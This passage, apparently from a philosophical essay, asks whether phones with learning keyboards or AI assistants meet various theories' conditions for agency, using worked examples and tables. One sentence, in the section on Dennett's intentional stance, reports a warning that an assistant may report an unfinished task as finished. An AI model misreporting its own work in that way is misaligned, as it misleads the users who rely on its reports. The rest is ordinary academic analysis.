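The basic phone fails the adaptability condition, but it can seem to meet it if an observer doesn't see what the phone has stored. Suppose that typing "Sam" into the contact search brings up one name, Sam. The owner then saves a new contact, Samira, and typing "Sam" now brings up both names. An observer who records only the search box and its results, and not the list of contacts, sees the same input produce a different result after an interaction with the owner, so the phone's rule seems to have changed. If this were enough for adaptability, any device that stored something and used it later would be adaptable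 at some level of abstraction.

Floridi could reply that this is a strange level to choose, because the owner can look at the contact list and the alarm time. Once the observer records everything the screen can show, the search follows one fixed rule, "list the stored names that match". A software update does change the phone's rules, and it arrives through an interaction with the manufacturer's servers. However, the phone does not learn the new rules from its own experience, and Floridi wanted the adaptability condition to capture that kind of learning. The basic phone is therefore interactive and autonomous but not adaptable, like the juggernaut, so it is not an agent.

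### A keyboard that counts word pairs

The learning phone differs because its owner can't see everything the keyboard stores. Suppose the owner of the simple word-counting keyboard has typed "see you soon" three times and "see you later" twice. She then types "see you tonight" four times. If two words have the same count, the keyboard keeps its earlier suggestion.

| Times she has typed "see you tonight" | Count for "soon" | Count for "later" | Count for "tonight" | Suggestion after "see you" |
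|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | soon |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | soon |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | soon |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | soon |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | tonight |

Someone who records only the text and the suggestions would describe the keyboard's first rule as "after 'see you', suggest 'soon'". After the fourth message, the rule is "after 'see you', suggest 'tonight'". The owner's typing changed the rule, so the keyboard is adaptable at this level.

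An engineer who also records the counts would describe it differently. If c(w) is the number of times that the word w has followed "see you", the keyboard does two things:

add 1 to c(w) whenever the owner types w after "see you"

suggest the w for which c(w) is largest

The state has changed from (3, 2, 0) to (3, 2, 4), but neither instruction has changed, and the keyboard gets its new suggestion by applying the same rule to the new state. At the engineer's level, the keyboard is not adaptable, for the same reason that Menace isn't when someone looks inside its boxes.

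Floridi's definition of adaptability complicates this verdict. He adds that if an agent stores its rules as part of its internal state, and an observer can make them out at the chosen level, then adaptability may follow from interactivity and autonomy. That would suggest that the keyboard remains adaptable when the counts are visible, since an observer can read the rule "suggest 'tonight'" off them. But on Floridi's treatment of Menace, seeing that a rule depends on the stored state removes adaptability. The difficulty is that "rule" can mean either "suggest 'tonight'", which changes, or "suggest the most frequent word", which doesn't. The verdict on Menace requires the second meaning whenever the observer can see the code.

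On the strict reading of autonomy, the keyboard is not autonomous, because it makes suggestions only when someone types. Taken alone, it would therefore not be an agent at any level considered so far. On the looser reading that Menace seems to need, the keyboard is autonomous as long as the counts are hidden, because "see you" sometimes produces "soon" and sometimes "tonight". The phone as a whole is autonomous on both readings because it has a clock. On the strict reading, though, the phone is an agent because its alarm is autonomous and its keyboard is adaptable, even though the two programs are unrelated. This makes the phone's agency look rather accidental, but Floridi and Sanders's conditions do not obviously rule it out, since they apply to whatever system the observer has picked.

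Floridi argues for preferring the owner's description to the engineer's. In the early days of computing, he says, interested users could read a program's code and inspect its whole state, so it made sense to include both in a description of the software. Users of modern software usually can't do this. His example is the iPhone app, which people download and run by tapping an icon, without access to the code. He thinks the appropriate level of description for such software hides the code entirely, and at that level a program that learns is an agent. He then argues that such systems may also be morally accountable, which requires further premises about good and harm.

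The argument reasonably describes what a phone's owner can say about the phone. It is less clear why the owner's view should determine what the phone is, when the engineers who wrote the keyboard can see the counts. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* distinguishes the user's view of a program from the designer's for this reason, and one of the main objections to the method has become that the answer depends on the observer's choice.

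### The phone with an assistant

A phone with an assistant is interactive, and it is autonomous on the strict reading because, like the others, it has a clock. The assistant itself is a better candidate than the keyboard. Suppose the diner from the earlier example asks it to book a ride home and puts the phone down. If she records only her own requests and what the phone eventually shows her, the assistant passes through several states without any input from her before it asks her to confirm the booking. An engineer who also recorded each screen of the taxi app would see the assistant respond to each new screen. These are responses to something outside the system only if the taxi app is not part of it. The assistant qualifies more easily on the looser reading, because language models usually choose each piece of a reply with some randomness, much as Menace draws a bead, so the same question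 can get two different answers.

The case for adaptability resembles the case for the keyboard, though on a larger scale. Using an assistant does not normally alter its language model, whose numbers stay fixed after training. But the software passes the model different material over time, such as earlier messages in the conversation or items from the user's files. Siri AI imitates its user's style, so if a user sends her sister many short, joking messages, its drafts for her sister may get shorter and more playful. To her, the assistant seems to have changed how it writes, but an engineer who could see the model's input would say that the same model had received a different input.

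In the results below for the three phones, "outside" means the observer records what a user can see, and "inside" means the observer also records the code and everything it stores.

| | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable from outside | Adaptable from inside | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic phone | Yes | Yes, through its clock | No | No | No |
| Learning phone | Yes | Yes, through its clock | Yes | No | From outside only |
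| Phone with an assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | From outside only |

The order differs from the one the computer scientists' definitions produced. Franklin and Graesser's definition admits the basic phone and an ordinary thermostat, but Floridi and Sanders exclude both because neither learns. Floridi and Sanders do not, however, require any agenda.

### Adding goals to the conditions

*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) criticises Floridi and Sanders's conditions for leaving out goals, even though people typically design artificial systems to achieve something. It combines their conditions with a theory of minimal agency that includes goal-directed behaviour, and arrives at four conditions: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity.

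Floridi had considered adding goals as a condition and decided against it. Because he agrees that artificial agents can behave in a goal-directed way, he thinks the condition would not distinguish them from human beings. He also wants to describe the effects of groups and organisations without first specifying their goals.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, start from the same three conditions, interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, which they take to be the foundation of basic agency, the simplest kind they recognise. They add that an agent must pursue goals of its own. Their example is a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency, because these systems optimise outcomes that somebody else specified.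 They say that language models such as ChatGPT rely on static data and can't learn from experience as it happens.

If Formosa and colleagues are right, neither the learning phone nor the phone with an assistant is an agent. They disagree with Floridi and Sanders partly because they read the original conditions more strictly. They describe autonomy as showing "a degree of self-determination", which no one would say of a pendulum. They also take the inside view when they claim that language models do not adapt. That claim is correct about a trained model whose numbers stay fixed, but a user who says her assistant now writes differently to her sister is describing the whole phone, including what it has stored about her.

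Their point about goals does not depend on the level of abstraction in the same way. The keyboard has the goal of predicting the next word, which the engineers chose, and the assistant may have the goal of getting the diner home, which the diner chose. Franklin and Graesser accepted such goals as enough. Formosa and colleagues hold that a goal from outside gives a machine only the appearance of agency, however much the machine learns from its owner.

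## Does agency depend on how a device is described?

Suppose the company that makes the learning phone publishes the code of its word-counting keyboard and a way to view the counts on a laptop. Until then, the owner could say that the keyboard's rule changed with her typing, so her phone was an agent on Floridi and Sanders's conditions. When she reads the code, she sees that the keyboard has always followed the same two instructions, and she has to conclude that her phone is not an agent, even though nothing has happened to the phone.

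The objection is that calling a phone an "agent" in this sense describes what the observer knows, not what the phone is. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, raise it against a more recent theory. They argue that if agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, it can't be an objective feature of a system. That would be a problem for ethics, because most people think a person remains answerable for an act even if a bystander learns more neuroscience.

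Part of the objection confuses "relative" with "subjective". A phone on a train table is at rest relative to the passenger and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to someone on the platform, and neither speed is a matter of opinion. Similarly, the keyboard's rule changes relative to a record of text and suggestions, while the calculator's doesn't, and that difference would exist even if nobody were looking. However, nobody needs a single answer to how fast the phone is *really* moving, whereas people who ask whether a phone is an agent usually want one because they plan to act on it.

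### One phone and three observers

Floridi replies that he accepts pluralism about levels of abstraction but not relativism. Several levels may be legitimate, but some suit a given task better than others, for instance because they are more informative, explain more or fit the data better. He adds that two analyses can be compared fairly only if they use the same level. The owner who says the keyboard adapts and the engineer who says it doesn't are not yet contradicting each other, because they are describing it at different levels.

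To test this reply, suppose the learning phone's call filter silences a call from a hospital, so the owner misses the chance to speak to her father before an operation. Three people then examine the phone.

To stop this from happening again, the owner needs to know which calls came in, which ones rang and which ones she had marked as spam. At this level of description, the filter learns from her, so the phone counts as an agent. The description is also useful, because she can see from it that she should unmark some numbers.

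A repairer wants to know whether the phone is broken. He checks the speaker and the software version, makes a test call, and perhaps restores the factory settings. He treats the filter's scores as stored data that a reset will clear, so he has no reason to describe the phone as adaptable.

To find out why the phone silenced this particular call, an accident investigator needs the filter's code, its scores on that day and the history of the owner's marks. She might find that the owner had marked six sales calls as spam, that their numbers began with the same digits as the hospital's, and that the engineers had written the filter to generalise from those digits. At her level, the filter followed one fixed rule throughout, so the phone is not an agent. She also learns how the engineers' rule and the owner's marks combined to block the call, which the owner could not learn.

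Floridi is right that not every level of description is suitable, since a record of the phone's colour would help none of these people. But his ranking of levels can be applied only after someone has chosen a purpose. The purpose closest to ethics here, finding out what went wrong and whose choices caused it, is best served by the level at which the phone is not an agent. Floridi prefers the owner's level for modern software because the owner can't see the code, but that reason depends on her access, which a court order could change.

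The reply would be stronger if one level of abstraction were the natural one for moral questions. In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Lucas denies that any level is natural, and he finds the one that Floridi and Sanders use for morality too artificial and too simple. Without a natural level, Floridi and Sanders need a moral reason to prefer the owner's view, and the three conditions do not provide one.

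### When it pays to call something an agent

An older approach, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, avoids choosing observables in advance. It recommends describing a thing as an agent when doing so helps predict what it will do. As Orseau, McGill and Legg explain in *Agents and Devices* (2018), Dennett contrasts two ways of predicting a thing's behaviour. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The intentional stance involves "treating it as if it were a rational agent" and asking what it would do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett also describes a design stance, which relies on how the thing is meant to work.

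The approach rules out Shoham's light switch, because attributing beliefs to the switch does not improve predictions of its behavior. Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, which Orseau and colleagues illustrate with the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

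A calculator is like the light switch, since arithmetic already predicts what it will display. When describing the calculator as wanting something leads to a different prediction, that prediction is less accurate. For example, a cheap calculator that keeps eight digits and drops the rest shows 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3. Anyone who knows the design can predict this, but someone who assumes the calculator wants to be right would expect 1.

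The phone with an assistant is more like AlphaGo. Suppose its owner asks for a ride to the airport. An observer who assumes the assistant is trying to book one can predict that it will open a taxi app, enter the airport as the destination and perhaps try another app if the first has no cars. Predicting the same taps from the language model's numbers would take an enormous calculation. Predicting from goals is still far from perfect. Google warns that its assistant may report an unfinished task as finished, and predicting that kind of mistake requires some knowledge of how such systems work.

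This approach still makes agency depend partly on the observer. An engineer with enough computing power could predict the assistant's next tap by running a copy of the model, without mentioning goals. Dennett's approach makes it reasonable for the owner to speak of goals, but people disagree about whether the phone must also have real intentions.

### Scoring two kinds of prediction

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They imagine an observer watching a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step. The observer considers two sets of hypotheses.

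Under a device hypothesis, the system follows a rule that maps past inputs and outputs directly to probabilities for the next output. Under an agent hypothesis, the system has a goal. The observer works out which actions would best achieve that goal and expects the system to choose one of them, apart from occasional mistakes.

Let M_d be the average probability that the device hypotheses gave to the behaviour that actually occurred, with more weight on hypotheses the observer found likelier beforehand. Let M_g be the corresponding average for the agent hypotheses. If the observer starts by thinking that the system is equally likely to be a device or an agent, Bayes' rule gives

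P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Suppose an observer watches the assistant make ten taps. Her guess about its goal gives each tap a probability of 0.8, while her best mechanical rule gives each a probability of 0.5. The ten taps favor the agent description by (0.8 / 0.5)¹⁰, or about 110 to 1. If she started at even odds, the probability that the assistant is an agent is now roughly 99%. For the calculator, a mechanical rule gives every correct display a probability of nearly 1, so no guess about its desires can predict the displays noticeably better.

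Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device rules depended only on what was in front of the triangle and on its last move. Their agent hypotheses gave it the goal of reaching one of the balloons. These are some of their results, converted into odds:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
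|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Headed for the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip scored higher than the direct one because the blue balloon was hard to reach. A simple reactive rule would have been very unlikely to get the triangle there, even by an inefficient route.

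In another of their trials, which bears directly on the objection, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The agent description won easily when the experimenters allowed for agents that sometimes change goals, but the device description won easily when they assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout. The path was identical in both cases, so the result depended on the observer's assumptions about agents.

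Orseau and colleagues accept this, calling the probability subjective and saying that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. An engineer who has the keyboard's code can predict every suggestion exactly, so she will classify it as a device, while its owner may reasonably classify it as an agent that is trying to guess her next word. But once an observer has stated her assumptions, the device's behaviour determines the classification, so she can't call the calculator an agent just because she wants to.

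### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that watching what a system does is not enough to identify an agent. In their example, an observer who scores only actual behaviour might mistake a rock for an agent because it happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. But the rock would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A profit-maximising firm, by contrast, would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

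They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. An experimenter can often test this by changing the effects and checking whether the policy changes.

In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

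0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse switches to going left, its policy responds to the consequences of its actions, so it is an agent. The experimenter could also leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. It should then learn to choose left in order to end up on the right.

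A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice. It would still respond to changes in how it gets the cheese, which indicates that cheese was the goal and position only a means of reaching it.

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat is not an agent because it does not adapt. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they say that when an AI system learns by trial and error and its policy no longer changes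 after training, the training process is in general an agent but the finished system is not.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on this one. "Functional" here means that the definition concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences.

### What adapts in a phone

The basic phone's alarm fails the test. If its owner starts wearing earplugs and the noise no longer wakes her, the alarm still makes the same noise every morning. The company's engineers do the adapting, since they would have designed a different alarm if noise didn't wake people. The phone's temperature control fails for the same reason as the thermostat. If slowing the processor somehow made the phone hotter, the program would keep slowing it down.

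The learning phone is less straightforward, because a device can learn without learning what its own actions do. Suppose a fault swaps two words, so that the owner sees "later" when the keyboard program picks "soon", and "soon" when it picks "later". She still usually wants to type "soon".

The simple word-counting keyboard does not adapt to this, because it learns which words its owner uses but not what effect its suggestions have. It picks "soon", the owner sees "later", and she types "soon" by hand. The keyboard then adds one to its count for "soon" and makes the same choice next time.

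A slightly different keyboard might raise a word's score when the owner taps its suggestion and lower the score when she ignores it. With the fault in place, this keyboard also starts by picking "soon", but the owner sees "later" and ignores it, so the score for "soon" falls. Eventually the program picks "later", the owner sees "soon" and taps it, and the score for "later" rises. The keyboard now does the opposite of what it did before because its actions have the opposite effect, as the mouse does on very slippery ice, so it is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

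Many real keyboards use a neural network that the company trained in advance. If the network stays fixed on the phone, it will not adapt to the fault either, though the company could retrain it on data that includes the fault.

| Program | What has changed | What adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Noise no longer wakes the owner | Its makers |
| Keyboard that counts typed words | Two suggestions swap places | Its makers |
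| Keyboard with a fixed network | Two suggestions swap places | Its training, if the company repeats it |
| Keyboard that scores taps on its suggestions | Two suggestions swap places | The keyboard itself |

The test becomes very easy to pass if it includes a device's makers. If nails had been softer, toolmakers would have made hammers differently, so a hammer together with its makers also passes. Kenton and colleagues have a good reason to include the makers, since simple systems often get their apparent purposes from whatever process created them. But for the hammer and the alarm, passing is evidence that the makers are agents, which nobody doubted.

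The phone with an assistant is hard to classify. If its owner tells it that the green button in her taxi app now cancels a ride, and it uses a different button from then on, it seems to have changed its policy because an action has a new effect. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test this way because they can be told about the change. An engineer could reply that the model's weights have stayed the same and that the owner's message was only another input. Whether the policy has changed depends on whether "policy" covers only the model or also what the software has stored about the taxi app.

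The same choice arises for the keyboard that learns from taps. An engineer could treat the scores as inputs and "pick the word with the highest score" as the policy. That policy never changes, so she would find no agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes, and that the level of detail may affect whether the modeller finds any agents. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, they give the owner and the engineer an experiment to run together. Both would see that the tap-scoring keyboard recovers from the fault and the word-counting one does not, even if they still disagreed about the word "agent".

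### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) think that no definition of agency can avoid choices by the observer. They start from a widely used account in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer must make a separate decision before applying each of these four conditions, and they call the four decisions together a reference frame.

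They illustrate the boundary problem with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Phones raise the same problem in practice. The models behind Siri AI run partly on Apple's servers, so an observer can draw the boundary around the phone alone or around the phone and the servers together. If most of the work for a request happens on the servers, most of the agent, if there is one, is outside the phone.

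Abel and colleagues draw on Kenton and colleagues to argue that whether a system counts as the source of its action depends on which variables the observer includes. The alarm seems to start ringing by itself if the observer leaves out that the owner set it the night before.

They argue that an observer can interpret any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that temperature as its goal and achieves it perfectly, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude these cases, the observer needs a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and the behaviour alone does not provide it.

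One observer may count any change in output as adaptation, so that even the calculator adapts when someone presses a different key. Another may say that a system has not adapted if it always responds to the same input in the same way.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. They make a good case that each condition requires some prior choice. They also call these choices arbitrary, a stronger claim that needs more support. For example, a doctor has to choose a cut-off before diagnosing high blood pressure, but some cut-offs predict strokes much better than others. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame but suggest Dennett's criterion of usefulness as one candidate.

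### Attempts to limit the observer's freedom

Kagan and colleagues try to find something that doesn't depend on the observer. They sort systems into three classes by how they process information. A Class I system reacts to its current input and has no memory. A Class II system has an internal state, so its response also depends on earlier inputs, but it always combines them in the same way. In a Class III system, that way of combining them changes as a result of the system's own activity. In their notation, with input I, response R and a small error ε, a Class III system follows

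R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Here T is the operation that turns an input into a response, and G is the rule that updates T after each response. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough. They put a simple thermostat in Class I. The basic phone's calculator seems to belong in Class II, and the keyboard that learns from taps in Class III.

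They also show that the difference can appear in measurements. In simulations, they compared an electronic component that has memory with a version that also adjusts its own sensitivity. When the signal changed gradually, the ordinary component's sensitivity settled at a constant value, while the adaptive version's kept changing.

This probably does not remove the observer's choice, because the measurements, though objective, do not determine which description to use. Kagan and colleagues describe T as "a state variable", and G stays fixed. An engineer could therefore count T as part of the system's memory and G as part of its permanent rule, which would turn a Class III system into a Class II system with a larger memory. The same difficulty arose with the matchbox machine Menace.

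In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) accept that agency can appear at different levels of description and ask what limits apply to finding it. They extend the approach of Kenton and colleagues. An observer may replace a detailed model with a simpler one only if the simpler model gives the right results when someone intervenes on the system.

They answer the example of a rock with a goal by distinguishing trivial agents from non-trivial ones. If every outcome satisfies a goal equally well, any behavior is optimal, so anything counts as an agent with respect to that goal. Describing a system this way produces no false predictions, but no informative ones either. A non-trivial agent must also behave differently in some changed circumstances.

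They then prove that if none of the parts that produce the behaviour change how they work in response to the rest of the system, a more abstract description can't turn those parts into a non-trivial agent as long as it keeps different inputs separate. The contact search seemed to adapt only because the observer broke this second condition, treating a phone with one Sam saved and a phone with Sam and Samira saved as the same case. An observer can therefore find an agent in the basic phone only by ignoring differences that affect what the phone does.

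Jørgensen and colleagues also tested whether countries behave like single agents, using a simulation of 1,000 citizens in five countries who voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. With median voting, this method reduced the error by 88.6% compared with assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the method did 9.3% worse than that assumption. The researchers described countries as agents in both cases, but whether the description worked depended on how the countries made decisions.

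This is the best available reply to the objection, but it is only partial. An observer decides what to record and which description to try, but not whether the device behaves as the description predicts. However, two descriptions can both predict well and still differ on whether there is an agent, as the owner's and the engineer's do for the keyboard. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) recommends giving up on modelling agents from outside because of a related problem, that the result may vary with how much agency the observer assumes. It proposes instead to explain how a system initiates its own acts.

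In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) see agency as a status that arises in social interactions and can vary with the observer and the legal context. They point out that some people have an interest in what counts as an agent, since blame may move from a company and its developers to an AI model if the public comes to regard the model as "agentic". In the case of the missed hospital call, the filter's makers would have the same reason to prefer the owner's description, because it omits the rule they wrote, which the investigator's description includes.

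## Theories on which acting takes intentions or a living body

A sleeping woman's heart pumps blood. The heart is a minimal agent, like a tree that grows leaves, but neither the heart nor the woman performs an act when it beats. Many philosophers conclude that having effects is not enough to make something an agent, even if its behaviour fits a pattern neatly. Some think an agent needs intentions, and others think it must maintain itself roughly as a living thing does.

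### Doing and acting

Alvarez and Hyman's *Agents and their actions* describes an agent as something or someone that makes things happen, and notes that people say oxygen rusts iron just as they say beavers build dams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest known use of "agent" in English is in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force that can act on matter. So people who call a phone an agent because it makes things happen are not misusing the word.

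Philosophers of action study a narrower class of events. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) asks what separates a person's actions from things that merely happen in her life. He thinks waking up is perhaps something he does, but not an action. Grammar does not distinguish the two, because "I danced" and "I contracted malaria" have the same form, and "he coughed" can describe either a deliberate or an involuntary cough. So the sentence "the phone sent the message" does not show that the phone acted.

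### Intentional under some description

Davidson finds his answer by comparing three ways of spilling coffee. In the first, he spills it on purpose. In the second, he means to spill a cup of tea, but the cup turns out to hold coffee. In the third, somebody jiggles his hand. He spills the coffee in all three cases, but when somebody jiggles his hand, the spill is not his action. When he mistakes the coffee for tea, the spill is his action, because he intended to spill what was in the cup, and "spilling the coffee" is another description of the same event.

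On this view, something a person does is her action if it was intentional under at least one description. Many mistakes therefore count as actions. Someone who miscalculates a tip intends to calculate it, though not to get it wrong. A cheap calculator that shows 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3 has made a mistake in this sense only if it was trying to do something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls this the standard conception of action and traces it to Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe. In a passage that O'Brien quotes in *Actions and questions*, Anscombe says that an action is intentional if a "Why?" question applies to it in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. "Why did you turn on the light?" can be answered with a reason, such as "To find my keys". The answer to "Why is your heart beating so fast?" is usually only a cause, such as "Because I ran upstairs".

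The standard theory, which Davidson's work made possible, adds that the person's desires, beliefs or intentions must cause the action in the right way. The words "in the right way" are there to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the man to fall, but he did not let go intentionally. Similarly, someone thinking of sending an angry message might tremble at the thought and hit "send" by accident. The encyclopedia describes such cases as the most serious problem for the theory, because it is hard to say in general what the right way is.

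Himma counts only intentional beings, such as people and dogs, as agents. If this is right, a computer must have intentional states to be an agent, however complicated its behaviour is.

Philosophers disagree even about which animals have such states. Davidson thought that having beliefs and desires requires language, which rules out Himma's dogs. Others credit an animal with beliefs and desires when this best explains what it does. Sometimes a drive, which need not represent anything, explains the behavior more simply and just as well. The basic phone is an easier case, because a description of its program explains everything it does without mentioning beliefs or desires.

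### Whose intention sends the message?

Suppose a woman writes her brother a birthday message at eleven at night and sets her phone to send it at eight the next morning. The phone's scheduling program, which works like an alarm, sends the message while she is still asleep.

Suppose a woman schedules a message for her phone to send to a man at eight. The clock reaching 8:00 causes the phone to send it, but the reason for acting is hers, since she wants it to be the first thing he reads. The phone's designers wanted owners to be able to schedule messages, which explains why the phone has the feature but not why this message went to this man at eight. Given her intention and the designers', there is nothing left for an intention of the phone's own to explain.

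On Davidson's account, the woman can also be the agent of something that happens while she is asleep. He holds that people act most directly by moving their bodies, in a broad sense that includes standing still and making decisions, and that they do everything else by causing effects through those movements. Someone who poisons another person's morning grapefruit is the agent of the killing, because putting in the poison caused the death. Likewise, the woman is the agent of sending the message, because her taps on the screen cause it to go.

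It is harder to say *when* she sent it. Davidson discusses a similar puzzle about whether Odysseus killed Antinous when he shot the arrow or when Antinous died, and he eventually gave up his first answer. But nobody thinks the puzzle shows that the arrow might be the killer.

Suppose the woman quarrels with her brother at midnight and forgets to cancel the message. The phone sends it at eight, when nobody wants it sent. Her earlier intention still explains the event even though she no longer has it, so the phone is not acting by itself. Similarly, the grapefruit would not become the murderer if the poisoner had a change of heart during the night.

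### Intentionality of its own

The message in the phone's memory is about a birthday, so the phone contains something with intentionality, as a birthday card does. The card is about a birthday only because people write and read it that way, while the woman's belief that her brother was born in May is about him without anyone having to interpret it. Philosophers usually call the card's intentionality derived and the belief's original. The phone's goal of sending this message at eight derives its intentionality from the owner, and the phone's general rule for scheduled messages derives its intentionality from the designers.

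The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that machines can never be "original agents", meaning agents in their own right. As *Machine Intentions* reconstructs her argument, an original agent must be able to form intentions, which are thoughts of the kind "I shall do A" that the thinker endorses. Forming them requires a first-person perspective that cannot be reduced to anything else, and machines necessarily lack one. *Machine Intentions* points out that this conclusion covers every possible machine only if Baker's reason for denying machines the perspective does too. The message "I'll send it at eight" on a phone's screen does not show that the phone has a first-person perspective, but the weakness of that evidence does not prove that no machine could have one.

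A common reply is that no observable test distinguishes original from derived intentionality. We never see other people's intentions either, and we judge them by what they say and do. If two phones behaved identically and only one had intentions of its own, nobody watching could tell which. *Do others mind?* takes the related position that it is philosophically unsound to require an artificial moral agent to have internal mental states.

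But people can observe more than behaviour. A perfect forgery of a banknote might pass every test at a shop's till, but it would still be a forgery because of where it was printed, and the police could find that out. Similarly, an engineer can check how the phone got its goal of sending a message at eight and find that the owner typed it in. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde say more generally that, for features such as having norms of one's own, evidence from behaviour alone is much weaker than a study of the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

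This answers the reply for the scheduled message, but it doesn't explain why the origin of a goal should matter. People also get their goals from sources such as their genes, parents and schools. Striano uses this comparison in *Can artificial agents act?* (2024), where he says that holding the makers of a learning machine responsible for its later behaviour would be like holding his parents or teachers responsible for what he is writing. The comparison works badly for the basic phone, because the phone's owner chose the words, the recipient and the time, while Striano's teachers gave him the ability to write but did not choose his sentences. The comparison would work better for a machine whose makers and users had given it only a general ability.

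### A phone and a bacterium

The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie points out that starting from human intentions makes it hard to say what simpler creatures do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats purposeful activity as a separate level between involuntary behaviour and intentional action, and gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider. The spider can move towards something without an intention that it could put into words or reflect on.

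Barandiaran and colleagues complain that many definitions of agency, including Russell and Norvig's and Franklin and Graesser's, depend on undefined words such as "perceiving" and "goal". They propose three conditions for being an agent, each of which a bacterium can meet.

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. The parts of a clock are physically attached, but what belongs to it *as a clock* still depends on the people who use it to tell the time. A living cell, by contrast, makes its own membrane and keeps repairing the network of chemical reactions that produces it. Barandiaran and colleagues borrow a phrase from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who said that a living thing's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". If every agent needed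 an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

An agent must also be a source of its exchange with its surroundings. A woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it drop through the air in almost the same way, but the diver made the drop happen by moving her muscles at the edge. Barandiaran and colleagues write S for the state of the system, E for the state of its environment, and Q for the conditions that govern how the two affect each other:

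dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is one or more of the conditions in Q

The first two equations treat the system and its environment alike, since the change in each depends on both. In the third, the system alters some of the conditions over a period T. The diver, for example, changes whether the ground is holding her up. An agent does this repeatedly and systematically, though not all the time.

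Finally, the agent must follow a norm of its own. A bacterium's own organisation makes not finding food a failure, because the processes that make up the bacterium eventually stop without food. A planet, by contrast, cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. Norms that somebody else has imposed do not count, so Barandiaran and colleagues say researchers should not treat a system that optimises a function fixed from outside as a model of agency.

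The first four rows of the table give their verdicts, and the last applies their conditions to a phone with a low battery.

| System | Marks itself off | Source of the exchange | Norm of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
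| Phone saving its battery | No | Partly | No | No |

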